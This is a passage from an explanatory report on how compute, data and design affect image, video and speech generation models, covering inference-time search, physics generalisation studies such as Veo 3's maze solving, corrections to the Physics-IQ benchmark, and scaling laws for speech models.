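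The gains from generating more candidates also shrink quickly. *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (2025) describes an experiment in which Infinity-2B, an autoregressive model, generated 500 pictures for each of 200 prompts. The best score rose with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so going from 10 candidates to 100 helps only about as much as going from 1 to 10. *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning* (2026) describes a more efficient method, which starts with many candidates and drops the weakest before they are finished. With this method, small models matched or beat larger ones at similar total compute. These experiments grade pictures with automatic scores, sometimes the same ones used to pick the best candidate, so people may notice less improvement than the scores show.

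Search also has to be repeated for every picture, whereas training happens once. Suppose a model has 6 billion parameters and uses 4,096 tokens and 100 passes per picture.

1. One picture takes 2 × (6 × 10⁹) × 4,096 × 100, or about 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP.
2. Nine extra candidates take about 4.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.
3. After about 10 million pictures, the extra candidates have used as much compute as Z-Image's entire training.

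A distilled model with 8 passes reaches that point after about 130 million pictures. Search therefore makes most sense for someone who needs a few very good pictures, while for a popular product the same compute may be better used for training.

### Do the savings carry over to large runs?

Supporters of scaling can reply that efficient methods also improve large runs. Meta used several of them for Movie Gen, whose training also began at low resolution and ended with fine-tuning on chosen videos. But some savings fade as training continues, so design choices that suit a small budget can be wrong for a large one. ByteDance found that restricting attention to small windows of the video gave a lower loss early in training, but full attention reached a lower loss with more training.

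Chimera's nearly sevenfold gain in efficiency was also measured at only one model size. The direct test would be to repeat one of the low-budget recipes with ten times the compute and change nothing else, but none of the three developers reports doing so. The models from Mei and colleagues come closest to this test because they share one recipe, and their FID generally kept improving up to 5 billion parameters.

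Cheap models can also depend on expensive ones, as Open-Sora 2.0 does. HPC-AI Tech started from the weights of Flux, an image model with 11 billion parameters, and its cost figure leaves out the compute used to train Flux. By default, Flux also generates the first frame of each video, so it accounts for some of the visual quality and the match to the prompt. HPC-AI Tech did not train the same model from scratch for comparison, so we don't know how much starting from Flux saved.

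Alibaba trained Z-Image's generator itself but took the autoencoder from Flux and used one of its own language models, Qwen3-4B, to process prompts. It also added a larger pretrained model to rewrite prompts, because it found that the 6-billion-parameter generator had limited knowledge and reasoning. Seaweed-7B is the clearest exception to this reuse of existing models, since ByteDance trained both its generator and its autoencoder, but it also used the most compute of the three.

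Two models from 2026 rely on pretrained networks in another way. *SeFi-Image* (2026) describes a 5-billion-parameter image model that uses features from DINOv2, a network that recognises what pictures show. The generator removes noise from these features slightly ahead of the fine texture, so it determines the layout first. Training took 125,000 chip-hours on A800s, which are slower than H800s. Its developers estimate that this is 10% to 20% of Z-Image's compute, and they report similar or better scores on automatic tests.

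*Motif-Video 2B* (2026) reports 83.76% on VBench, an automatic video test, beating Wan 2.1, which has seven times as many parameters. Training used fewer than 10 million clips and under 100,000 H200 GPU-hours. The developers pushed the model's internal features towards those of a pretrained video network, but only early in training, because such guidance can limit a model later on. This is another sign that shortcuts may help less in longer runs.

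The published costs also cover only the successful run. Denain and Wu estimated that final runs used only a small share of other AI companies' research compute. If the share was the same for these projects, each would have cost four to ten times the published figure.

The last reply is that average scores hide weaknesses on difficult prompts. The table partly tests this using Alibaba's own GenEval results for Z-Image and Qwen-Image, which has more than three times as many parameters.

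| Skill | Z-Image | Qwen-Image |
|---|---|---|
| One object | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Two objects | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Colours | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Counting | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Position | 0.62 | 0.76 |

Z-Image is at least as good on the easier skills but clearly worse at counting and position. On another test, OneIG, it had the best overall score in English because it was very good at rendering text in images, but it scored 0.280 on reasoning, compared with 0.345 for OpenAI's GPT Image 1.

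On a third test, TIIF, Z-Image scored 12 points below both GPT Image 1 and Qwen-Image on basic instructions with short prompts. On advanced instructions, it scored 16 points below GPT Image 1 but only 6 below Qwen-Image. Average scores therefore hide differences, but a larger model's lead does not always grow as prompts get harder. These tests also can't show whether compute is responsible, since the models differ in data and design too. However, ByteDance attributes one weakness of Seaweed-7B, its poor rendering of small faces and delicate patterns, to limited compute.

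### How fast efficiency improves

Researchers have estimated efficiency gains in neighbouring fields. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) estimated that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given performance in classifying ImageNet photographs every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. At the central estimate, the same result takes 2.5 times less compute after a year. Algorithms contributed about as much to progress as additional compute did. For language models, Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* gives a halving time of about eight months, with an interval of 5 to 14 months.

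There seems to be no comparable estimate for image or video generators. Making one would require many models with known training compute and a shared measure of quality. Comparing two models is a poor substitute. SeFi-Image appeared seven months after Z-Image, and its developers' figures would imply that the compute needed for a given quality halves every two to three months. But the developers chose the comparison themselves, and SeFi-Image benefited from DINOv2 and a newer autoencoder.

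## Physics and unfamiliar tasks: what larger video models learn

Most of the scores in the earlier comparisons measure how realistic a video looks, but it can look realistic and still show something impossible, such as a ball that speeds up without a push. OpenAI and Sand.ai both attributed new abilities in Sora and MAGI-2 to scale, but neither showed that smaller versions lacked them.

The two best-known studies of what video models learn seem to conflict. Researchers at ByteDance and two universities found that larger models still broke simple laws of motion in situations outside their training data. Google DeepMind found that its Veo 3 model could solve mazes and many other problems it had not been trained for, and that it succeeded much more often than Veo 2.

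### Balls at unfamiliar speeds

*How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) tested a video model on a simulated world simple enough to measure exactly. The simulator produced 32-frame clips of flat, coloured balls in three situations: one ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding without losing energy, and one ball falling in a curve under gravity. A diffusion transformer received the first three frames, which are enough to work out each ball's speed, and generated the rest. A program then compared the speeds in the generated clip with the correct ones.

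The researchers trained models with 22.5 million, 89.5 million and 310 million parameters from scratch, on 30,000, 300,000 or 3 million clips. In the training clips, the balls' speeds ranged from 1 to 4 and their radii from 0.7 to 1.5, in the simulator's units. Some test clips stayed within these ranges, while others used slower, faster, smaller or larger balls, with speeds of up to 6.

Within the training range, larger models and more data reduced the error. For a ball moving at constant speed, it fell from 0.022 for the smallest model with the least data to 0.012 for the largest with the most. The measuring program has an error of 0.010 even on perfect clips, so almost no further improvement was possible. Outside the range, the largest model's error was 0.427, about 35 times higher. The 89.5-million-parameter model's errors showed no clear trend as its data grew (0.433, 0.328 and 0.358),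 and a model with 456 million parameters did no better.

Kang and colleagues concluded that scaling alone is not enough for a video model to discover physical laws, but their experiment supports a narrower claim because it covered only a small range of compute. Every model trained for 100,000 steps regardless of how many clips it had, so larger datasets added variety but no compute. Going from the smallest model to the 310-million-parameter one raised compute about 14-fold, which is small compared with the gap between research models and commercial ones.

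A much larger model would probably still have failed on this data, however. The training clips fit the law that balls keep their speed, but also any other rule that gives the same results for speeds between 1 and 4. More varied clips can show which rule applies to a ball moving at 6, but extra parameters cannot. The researchers tested the effect of variety by leaving a gap in the training speeds. Models trained only on very slow and very fast balls made a medium-speed ball's speed drift towards one extreme or the other. With a narrower gap, they got most of the unseen speeds right. In collisions, too, errors were small for unseen pairs of speeds surrounded by training examples, and grew large beyond the edge of the training data.

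### New combinations of familiar objects

Real videos constantly combine familiar things in new ways, but they rarely show a speed or size that no earlier video contained. To test whether models can handle new combinations, Kang and colleagues used a simulator in which balls, bars, jars and sticks fall and hit each other. Each scene contained a red ball and four of eight other kinds of object, which gives 70 possible combinations. They kept ten combinations for testing and trained models on 6, 30 or 60 of the others, with 100,000 clips per combination. Ten people then judged whether the generated clips obeyed the laws of physics. The table shows the share they judged abnormal.

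| Parameters | Combinations in training | Abnormal, familiar combinations | Abnormal, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 456 million | 6 | 3% | 67% |
| 456 million | 30 | 3% | 18% |
| 456 million | 60 | 2% | 10% |
| 89.5 million | 60 | 3% | 24% |

The six combinations in the smallest set already showed the model every pair of object types interacting, but it still failed on 67% of the new scenes. All four runs lasted a million steps with the same batch size, so the three larger models used the same compute. The drop in the failure rate from 67% to 10% therefore came entirely from more varied data.

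Making the model five times larger also helped, cutting the share of abnormal clips from 24% to 10% with 60 combinations. The two sizes were almost equal on familiar combinations, so nearly all the benefit appeared in scenes the model had not seen. Each model was trained only once and tested on 100 clips of new combinations, so the exact gain is uncertain. But this is fairly direct evidence that a larger model can handle more situations, not just draw the same ones better.

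### Copying the nearest example

When the models failed, they often seemed to reproduce the most similar training clip. Kang and colleagues trained one model on clips of fast balls moving right, and another on the same clips plus mirror images, with the balls moving left. When shown slow balls, the first model tended to speed them up. The second sometimes made a slow ball reverse direction partway through a clip, as if the closest match had been a training clip of a ball moving left.

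To find out what counts as similar, the researchers compared properties in pairs. For example, they trained a model only on red balls and blue squares, then gave it opening frames showing a blue ball. In the frames the model generated, the ball immediately turned into a blue square. Likewise, a red square turned into a red ball. This happened in all 1,400 tests, so colour mattered more than shape. Similar tests showed that colour mattered most, followed by size, speed and shape.

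The order probably depends on how many pixels each change affects. Changing a ball's colour alters every pixel in it, while turning it into a square alters only the corners. Kang and colleagues tested this explanation with a red ring and a blue ball, because turning a ring into a ball changes many pixels. The models no longer always kept the colour, and the red ring became either a red ball or a blue ring. The order therefore results from how these models measure error. A different encoder or set of shapes could change it, although it stayed the same when the researchers replaced their autoencoder with the one from CogVideo, an open video model.

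Despite copying, the models could still recombine some of what they had seen in training. A model trained on clips in which either of two objects moved while the other stood still could generate both moving at once. But if no training clip showed a red ball bouncing off a wall, the red ball sometimes vanished after a collision.

### What Veo 3 could do without special training

Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, took a finished commercial model and looked for the limits of its abilities. They gave Veo 3 a starting image and a written instruction, with no further training for the task. Across 62 informal tasks and seven measured ones, they analysed 18,384 videos. The tasks fall into four groups:

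- perceiving, such as outlining the edges in a photograph or removing blur
- modelling the world, such as showing whether an object floats or how a mirrored ball reflects a room
- manipulating, such as changing a background or turning a figure to face another way
- reasoning, such as solving mazes, completing symmetrical patterns or sorting numbers

For each informal task, the researchers made 12 videos and judged the results themselves. Veo 3 removed blur and drew the mirrored ball's reflections correctly every time. It filled in a 4×4 Sudoku in two-thirds of attempts, but popped numbered bubbles in the right order only once in 12. It also made basic physical errors. A falling glass landed without breaking and then righted itself, two colliding objects paused on impact before an invisible force pushed them together, and a golf ball passed through a vase neck too narrow for it.

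On the measured tasks, Veo 3 was much better at completing symmetrical patterns than Veo 2, which Google had announced about five months earlier. Veo 3 could also solve visual analogies that involved a change of colour or size, but both models did worse than random guessing when the analogy involved a rotation or reflection.

Some of the headline success rates should be compared with chance. In one task, the models had to arrange one to nine animals in a row without changing how many there were. Veo 3 got the number right at least once in ten attempts for up to 93% of the images. Random guessing from one to nine would do so for 69%, about the same as Veo 2.

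### The maze test, step by step

Mazes are the clearest case, because a program can check every move and a random path almost never works.

1. The researchers generated 50 mazes on a 5×5 grid, with a red circle at the start and a green one at the goal.
2. They asked the model to slide the red circle along the white path to the green circle without crossing a black wall.
3. A program followed the red circle through every frame. It rejected the video if the circle jumped over or cut through a wall, or if the goal moved.
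4. Each model made ten videos of each maze, and one legal solution was enough to count the maze as solved.

In ten attempts per maze, Veo 3 solved 39 of the 50 mazes (78%) and Veo 2 solved seven (14%). If every attempt at every maze had the same chance of success p, the chance of solving a maze in ten attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰, which gives a success rate per attempt of about 14% for Veo 3 and 1.5% for Veo 2. The true averages are probably somewhat higher, since some mazes are easier than others. Veo 3 therefore improved a great deal on Veo 2 but still failed most single attempts.

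A language model rewrites prompts before they reach Veo, so it may be responsible for some of the results. Wiedemer and colleagues think the language model probably solved the Sudoku. For mazes, they found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably find the path from the image alone, so the video model more likely solved them. Prompts can also make physics tests hard to interpret. As *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out, an apple in a generated video may fall because the model has learned how objects move or because the prompt describes the fall.

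The wording of a prompt also strongly affects results. In a symmetry task with random patterns, Veo 3's success rate ranged from 4% to 68% across ten prompts that asked for the same thing. Failure with one prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

The study shows that video models gained abilities from one generation to the next, but not how much of the improvement, if any, came from training compute. Google has not published the size or training compute of either model, and Veo 3 may also have had better data, captions or fine-tuning.

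### Do the two studies conflict?

The results are compatible because the studies tested different kinds of novelty. Kang and colleagues found no gain from scale when a quantity such as speed fell outside the range in the training data, but clear gains when familiar objects appeared in new combinations. A maze is a new arrangement of familiar walls and paths, and online videos may well include people solving mazes. Veo 3's success may therefore be another example of scale helping with new combinations of familiar things.

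"Zero-shot" means that the researchers added no training for a task. Similar videos may still have been in Veo 3's training data, and nobody outside Google can check because the company has not published that data. Kang and colleagues avoided this problem by training their own models from scratch, but their artificial world had so little variety that the training did little to push a model toward a general rule.

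They tried to connect the two settings by fine-tuning Stable Video Diffusion, a model trained on internet video, on balls moving at constant speed. Its error was 0.051 at speeds within the training range and 0.908 outside it, compared with 0.014 and 0.358 for their 89.5-million-parameter model. Broad training did not fix the problem here. But the pretrained model was worse even at familiar speeds, so it may simply have adapted badly to flat, coloured shapes.

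Later work suggests that models generalise some kinds of physics better than others. *ACWM-Phys* (2026) describes a video model that predicts the results of actions such as pushing or pouring. The model followed cubes accurately even when a scene had more of them than it had seen in training. When the researchers changed the amount of water poured, the video still looked plausible but the final water level was wrong. The model also made larger errors with soft objects and loose particles than with rigid cubes.

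*Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) looks for the same pattern inside video models. The researchers trained a linear readout to estimate physical quantities from a model's internal activity in one scene, then applied it to altered scenes, such as one with a soda can instead of a ball or five balls instead of two. They corrected only the readout's scale and offset, using ten videos of the new scene. Estimates of direction of motion generally transferred best, while those of radius and momentum transferred worst. This suggests that the models represent direction in a fairly general way but tie size and mass more closely to appearance.

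There may also be a limit to what any model can learn by watching. Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2026), in *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles*, argue that it is very hard for a model trained on video to tell causes from correlations, because it cannot intervene in the world as a child does when playing with toys. The argument is reasonable for rare events but weaker for everyday ones, since people in videos often push, drop and break things, and a model can learn from what happens next.

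### Comparing generated video with real experiments

Motamed and colleagues developed Physics-IQ, a test that compares generated videos with recordings of real experiments. Its 66 experiments, such as a ball knocking over dominoes, cover solids, fluids, light, heat and magnets. The researchers filmed each experiment twice from three angles. A model receives either a single image or the first three seconds of a recording and must generate the next five seconds.

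Of the four measures, one compares where movement occurs in the two videos, another compares where and when it occurs, and a third compares where and how much. Each of these three divides the area where both videos show movement by the area where either does. The fourth is the average squared difference between pixels. Two real recordings of the same experiment never match exactly, so a score of 100 means matching the first recording as closely as the second one does.

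According to *Physics IQ Benchmark*, the project's website, the original study found that physical understanding was "severely limited" in all the models it tested, including Sora and Runway, and that realistic video did not imply accurate physics.

Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, later found faults in the test. About 35% of the prompts were unclear, and 30% of the videos contained movement unrelated to the experiment. In one case, the prompt described a rubber duck sitting still on a table, and a model added a hand that reached for it. The new prompts describe the set-up but do not give away the outcome. The team also changed the scoring so that every experiment counts equally:

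score = ¼ × (r₁/v₁ + r₂/v₂ + r₃/v₃ + d/e)

Here r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the generated video's three overlaps with the first recording, and v₁, v₂ and v₃ are the second recording's overlaps with it. The second recording's pixel error is d, and the generated video's is e. Each fraction is capped at 1. A generated video with half the second recording's overlap on every measure and twice its pixel error would score 0.5, or 50%.

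The corrections changed the ranking of six models. Wan 2.2 fell from first place to third, and P-Video from fourth place to last. Small differences on the original test are therefore poor evidence about physics. *StrucPhysVideo* (September 2026) reported a score of 45.5% on the corrected version, the highest of 17 models. Its developers got the best results when they trained with captions that focused on physics.

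### What a physics score can miss

A single real recording is an awkward standard for events that could turn out in several ways. *What One Sample Cannot See* (2026) investigates why models can score higher on Physics-IQ when they use fewer denoising steps. One possible reason is that their videos become less varied. The expected squared difference between a generated video X and a real one Y is

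E|X − Y|² = |μX − μY|² + Var(X) + Var(Y)

where μX and μY are the average videos and Var measures how much the videos vary. A model can lower this error by reducing Var(X), even if its average video gets no closer to reality. A larger model that generated a wider range of realistic outcomes could thus lose points for doing so.

*CaliBench* (2026) tests whether outcomes in generated videos occur with the right frequency. The researchers generated 32 videos of each scene with Seedance 2.0. The frequencies of dice and card outcomes were far from the real odds, and raising the resolution from 480p to 720p did not help. For dice, about 42% of the probability was on the wrong outcomes. Each clip could look convincing on its own, so neither an arena vote nor a comparison with one recording would reveal the error.

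### Do larger models get physics right more often?

Nvidia's Cosmos 3 family of models for robotics and simulation includes Nano and Super, which *Physis-Lang* (2026) lists at 16 billion and 64 billion parameters. The table shows the scores that *Cosmos 3* (2026) reports for them on the original Physics-IQ test. "Best of several" means that a separate network picked the most physically plausible of several videos.

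| Model | From one image | From one image, best of several | From a 3-second clip | From a 3-second clip, best of several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 40.2 | 43.8 | 50.2 | 57.7 |
| Cosmos 3 Super | 43.8 | 48.9 | 59.7 | 63.4 |
| Sora 2 | 42.3 | 46.4 | – | – |
| Wan 2.2 | 38.3 | 44.4 | – | – |
| MAGI-1 | – | – | 56.0 | 62.6 |

The larger Cosmos model, Super, beat the smaller one, Nano, in every case, by 3.6 points when the models started from one image and by 9.5 points when they started from a clip. A still image does not show how fast anything is moving, which limits how well any model can do, so a clip probably gives a larger model more chance to use what it has learned. Choosing the best of several videos let Nano match Super's score when starting from one image, but not when starting from a clip.

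Human raters also scored the larger model somewhat higher on Human World Bench, which tests whether videos of people handling objects follow the instructions and obey physics. Super scored 71.9 and Nano 66.9. In Nvidia's previous generation, Cosmos-Predict2.5, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 38.7 and the 2-billion-parameter model 32.8. Within each generation, then, a model four to seven times larger scored five or six points higher. Nano, which has 16 billion parameters, scored 28 points higher than the older 14-billion-parameter model. Its slightly larger size can explain very little of that gain, but it may have been trained with much more compute.

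Better descriptions can also make up for a smaller model. *PhysVid* (2026) gives a 1.7-billion-parameter model extra physical information about separate parts of a video. The model scored about 33% higher than the 14-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.1 on the physical commonsense part of VideoPhy, a test of whether videos look physically plausible. On the newer VideoPhy2, its lead over the Wan models was only 5% to 8%, and its developers warn that scores can vary considerably between evaluations.

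The method in *Physis-Lang* improves captions, and it helped at every model size. Average scores on four physics tests rose by 3.2 points for a Cosmos 3 model with 4 billion parameters, and by 6.2 and 5.0 points for the larger Nano and Super models. The gains did not shrink steadily as models got larger.

### Keeping track of what the camera cannot see

The Rubik's Cube experiment by Guo and colleagues separates appearance from correctness more cleanly than any physics benchmark. The camera shows only three faces, so the model has to keep track of stickers that leave the picture and return several turns later. There are 18 possible first turns and 15 for each later one, since no face turns twice in a row, which gives about 46 billion sequences of nine turns. No model trained on more than 8 million videos, so almost every test was a new combination of familiar moves.

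The models learned to draw a cube long before they learned to colour it correctly. In one example, a model with 270 million parameters drew a proper cube after about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP of training. It first coloured all 12 visible stickers correctly after a sequence of four turns at about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, 17 times as much. Judged only by appearance, the model would have seemed to gain nothing from most of this training.

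More compute eventually raised accuracy substantially, but only with the right model size. The 1-billion-parameter model at first did much worse than the 70-million-parameter one, but with about 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP of training it got all the visible stickers right after 83.7% of turns. The smaller model had reached 44.6% with about a thirtieth of that compute. Training a small model for longer helped little. When Guo and colleagues increased the training of a 120-million-parameter model from 5 million to 8 million videos, its accuracy rose only from 48.1% to 49.3%.

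The cube itself is fairly easy to learn. The researchers also trained networks with 2.8 million parameters to predict the sticker colours without making a video. After 20 turns, these networks predicted all the visible colours correctly in 94% to 99.9% of tests, using hundreds to thousands of times less compute than the best video model. Most of the video models' difficulty seems to come from tracking hidden colours through pictures, because their accuracy also rose sharply when the video showed all six faces.

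Changes to the training method and the network could therefore matter as much as scale. Training a 20-million-parameter video model to also predict the colours as symbols raised its accuracy from 31.1% to 67.3% with the same number of videos. In an earlier comparison of networks with about 95 million parameters, a wide network with 10 layers reached 37.2%, while a narrow one with 22 layers reached 3.7%. A developer who tested only the narrow design might have concluded that video models of this size cannot learn the task.

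## Speech, sound and music models

Researchers have studied scaling more in speech than in any other kind of audio. Speech, unlike pictures, can be transcribed, so they can also study how much more compute a model needs to learn language from recordings than from text.

### Why sound needs so many tokens

People in conversation say about three words a second, or about four tokens of text. In Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Open Discrete Audio Foundation Models with Interleaved Semantic, Acoustic, and Text Tokens*, the same second of speech takes 100 tokens. Their encoder, Mimi, works as follows:

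1. It divides the recording into 12.5 frames per second.
2. For each frame, it picks one token from a list of 2,048 that mainly captures what the speaker is saying.
3. It picks seven more tokens for acoustic detail, such as the speaker's voice and background noise.
4. That makes 12.5 × 8 = 100 tokens per second.

An hour of speech becomes 360,000 tokens, while its transcript has about 14,400. By the 6ND formula, training a model of a given size on the recording takes about 25 times as much compute as training it on the transcript. Most of the extra tokens encode how the words sound.

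Acoustic detail makes it harder for a model to learn language. Manakul and colleagues trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens, once with only the content token from each frame and once with all eight tokens. They then tested each version on pairs of spoken sentences, one grammatical and one not. The content-only version assigned a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in 58.6% of pairs, while the eight-token version did so in 50.9%, close to the 50% expected by chance. The eight-token version was better at detecting a change of voice or background partway through a recording (70.1% against 67.3%).

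One likely reason is that the content-only version processed eight times as much speech. It uses 12.5 tokens per second, so 30 billion tokens cover about 670,000 hours, counting repeats. At 100 tokens per second, they cover only about 83,000 hours. But content tokens alone cannot reproduce a speaker's voice, so a general speech generator needs acoustic tokens too.

### Dividing the compute for a speech model

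Manakul and colleagues built autoregressive models that can transcribe speech, read text aloud and continue a recording. The training data alternated between short stretches of speech and their transcripts, and 5% of it was ordinary web text. To find the best model size, they applied the fixed-budget method that Hoffmann and colleagues had used for text. They trained 64 models with 77 million to 4.2 billion parameters at seven compute budgets from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

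The best model size N grew with compute C as C^0.367, and the best amount of data D as C^0.579. With ten times more compute, the best model is 2.3 times larger and trained on 3.8 times more data. These factors should multiply to ten, since C = 6ND, but their product is only 8.8. The team fitted the two laws separately, so the mismatch gives a rough idea of their error.

If data should grow faster than model size, the best number of tokens per parameter rises with compute. Manakul and colleagues estimate about 13 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 58 at 10²³ FLOP. They suggest that audio models need extra data because each token carries little information. That could explain why the ratio rises, but not why it starts below the usual 20 for text. Under their scaling law, the ratio passes 20 only at about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, beyond the largest budget they used for the fit. They also note that small budgets may have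 exaggerated the trend.

### What improved in the larger models

Ranking the 64 models by validation loss gave almost the same order as ranking them by transcription errors or by how clearly they read text aloud, with rank correlations of about 0.95 and 0.96 (1 would be a perfect match). Loss was a poor guide to grammar in speech, because every model still scored close to chance.

The team then did four larger training runs, called SODA, on 500 billion tokens each. The largest used 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. All four used the same data, so the differences in the table come from model size and the compute that increases with it. Lower error rates are better.

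| Measure | 135 million | 600 million | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words wrong when transcribing | 28.1% | 10.2% | 7.0% | 5.0% |
| Words wrong when reading aloud | 11.2% | 7.6% | 6.9% | 6.1% |
| Similarity to the target voice | 0.500 | 0.555 | 0.560 | 0.560 |
| Noticing acoustic changes (chance 50%) | 70.0% | 70.1% | 70.6% | 70.4% |
| Grammar in speech (chance 50%) | 50.1% | 51.2% | 51.4% | 52.4% |
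| Common sense in text (chance 25%) | 28.7% | 35.8% | 44.5% | 52.6% |

Voice similarity stopped improving at 1.7 billion parameters, and the ability to notice acoustic changes hardly improved at all. Manakul and colleagues think the encoder or the quality of the recordings limits this ability. Grammar was improving, but very slowly. The small content-only model had scored 58.6% on the same grammar test with about a fortieth of the largest model's compute, so the choice of tokens affected grammar more than a fortyfold increase in compute did.

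The choice of recordings could matter as much as model size. Manakul and colleagues changed the data for the last fifth of an early 600-million-parameter model's training. With Emilia, a collection of spontaneous speech, the model got 7.8% of words wrong when transcribing, close to the 1.7-billion-parameter model's result. With a collection of audiobooks, it got 92.6% wrong, probably because the transcripts lacked punctuation and capital letters and the clips were all of similar length.

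At 1.7 billion parameters, a model that started from a trained language model had more world knowledge than one trained from scratch, but its training was less stable. It also got 17.3% of words wrong when transcribing, compared with 7.0% for the model trained from scratch.

### Apple's diffusion models of speech

In *Scaling Properties of Continuous Diffusion Spoken Language Models*, Ramapuram, Dhekane and colleagues at Apple (2026) tested whether diffusion models learn spoken language more efficiently than models that predict one token at a time. They trained models on 7 million hours of mostly English conversation, with no text. Each model took 10 seconds of a recording as input and generated the next 30. The models worked directly on spectrograms, which record how strong each band of frequencies is over time. Each second was divided into 80 time slices, each counted as a token.

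The study covered ten budgets from 10¹⁸ to 10²¹ FLOP and models with 0.6 million to 11.5 billion parameters. Ramapuram and colleagues adjusted the learning rate for each size with μP and a related method, and repeated each run with at least three random seeds. Their fitted law is

L = 0.0055 + (0.0638/N^0.3995 + 29.77/D^0.5644)^0.7051

The outer exponent is an addition to the usual formula, which otherwise fitted the results poorly. Minimising the loss for a fixed budget has these consequences:

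1. The best model size grows as C^0.59 and the best amount of data as C^0.41. Ten times more compute calls for a model 3.8 times larger and 2.6 times more data.
2. At 10²¹ FLOP, the best model has about 820 million parameters and trains on 245 tokens per parameter, down from 400 at 5.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.
3. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 32% of the reducible loss.
4. The total loss falls from about 0.0075 at 10¹⁸ FLOP to 0.0061 at 10²¹. Another tenfold increase would lower it by only about 3%.

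Ramapuram and colleagues convert their ratio of 245 speech tokens per parameter into about 12 text tokens per parameter, since a second of speech contains 80 speech tokens but only four text tokens. Because text models usually use 20, they conclude that their models use compute more efficiently than text models at this scale. This does not follow, because the ratio describes how to divide compute between model size and data, not how much language a model learns from that compute.

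They also report that the choice of model size matters less as compute budgets grow, so a developer could pick a much smaller model with almost no sacrifice in performance. They treated losses within 0.001 of the best as equivalent. But according to their own scaling law, the best model at 10¹⁹ FLOP is also within 0.001 of the best at 10²¹, so by this standard a hundredfold increase in compute makes no difference. The curves do get flatter, but showing how much freedom developers have in choosing model size would require a much stricter tolerance.

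### From loss to the quality of speech

Loss does not measure whether generated speech sounds like language, so Ramapuram and colleagues designed a separate measure. They use a recogniser to turn real and generated recordings into phonemes, the basic sounds of speech. They then count how often each sequence of one to five phonemes occurs and calculate how much the frequencies differ between real and generated speech. A model that generates realistic sounds in unrealistic orders does badly on the longer sequences.

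To predict this score and others from the loss, they fitted an S-shaped curve:

M = ℓ + (h − ℓ) / (1 + exp(−k(L − L₀)))

M is the score, ℓ and h are its lower and upper limits, L₀ is the loss at the midpoint, and k sets how steep the curve is. Very weak models all score about the same, and so do very strong ones, so a straight line would not fit. For sequences of five phonemes, the combined law predicted scores on test runs with an average error of about 1%.

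The results depended on what the score measured:

- The phoneme measure improved steadily with compute.
- So did two automatic ratings of the content of the recordings, but on the fitted curves they level off below the ratings for real speech, however much compute a model gets.
- Automatic ratings of sound quality quickly reached the range for real recordings and then stopped improving.

Speech models can thus produce clean audio at a much smaller scale than they need to produce sensible content. The predicted ceiling on content is less certain, because it assumes that the S-shaped formula holds far beyond the amounts of compute tested.

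Apple then trained a model with 16 billion parameters on tens of millions of hours of speech. This model also received features from Whisper, a speech-recognition network trained on transcribed recordings, and took five minutes of context instead of 10 seconds. Its loss was 0.0047, below the supposedly irreducible 0.0055. The irreducible loss is therefore a limit only for a particular design and kind of input. The model produced emotional conversations with several speakers in several languages, but they still did not stay coherent for long. Ramapuram and colleagues concluded that scaling speech-only models further is impractical without a better representation, a better method or the addition of text.

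### How much more slowly speech models learn language

*Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (Cuervo and Marxer, 2024) gives the best-known estimate of the gap between speech and text models. Cuervo and Marxer trained more than 50 autoregressive speech models, with 20 million to 823 million parameters, on content tokens alone, at about 19 tokens per second of speech. They compared these with Pythia text models of up to 6.9 billion parameters on three tests. One test used pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. In the other two, the model chose between a right and a wrong ending for a short story. The wrong ending was off topic in one test and on topic but implausible in the other.

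Before levelling off, scores on all three tests rose as a power of compute.

| Test | Exponent for text | Exponent for speech | Speech compute needed to match ten times more text compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 0.066 | 0.021 | 1,400 times |
| Ending on topic | 0.039 | 0.025 | 36 times |
| Plausible ending | 0.046 | 0.017 | 500 times |

The last column comes from dividing the text model's exponent by the speech model's. For grammar, ten times more compute improves a text model's score by 16% (10^0.066 ≈ 1.16) but a speech model's score by only 5% (10^0.021 ≈ 1.05). To improve by 16%, the speech model needs about 1,400 times more compute (10^(0.066/0.021)).

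Cuervo and Marxer say that speech models need up to 1,000 times more compute than text models for equal performance. Their scaling exponents imply a larger gap, because a speech model must increase its compute about 1,000-fold to match each tenfold increase in a text model's compute. To match a hundredfold increase, it would need about 2 million times more compute.

That figure is only a rough estimate. Cuervo and Marxer warn that their extrapolations are optimistic, since scores level off as they approach their maximum. But they used the same peak learning rate for every model size, and Ramapuram and colleagues point out that this may have made speech look harder to scale than it is. The same practice distorted several of the image and video scaling laws.

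Better data also narrowed the gap. Cuervo and Marxer turned a collection of simple children's stories into 72,000 hours of synthetic speech and added it to the training data. Their best model then chose the on-topic ending 78.0% of the time, compared with 72.9% for an earlier speech model trained with about ten times as much compute. The 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model still scored 97.5%.

Cuervo and Marxer packed more speech into each token by merging common sequences of tokens into single ones. The loss fell with compute about as well as before, but the language scores improved more slowly, and the plausible-ending score did not improve. They had no explanation for this, but it means that a high token rate cannot be the whole reason why speech is hard to model.

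The three studies do not agree on how to divide compute:

| | Cuervo and Marxer | Manakul and colleagues | Ramapuram and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training method | Autoregressive | Autoregressive | Diffusion |
| Tokens per second | About 19 | 100 | 80 |
| Exponent for model size | About 0.5 | 0.367 | 0.59 |
| Exponent for data | About 0.5 | 0.579 | 0.41 |
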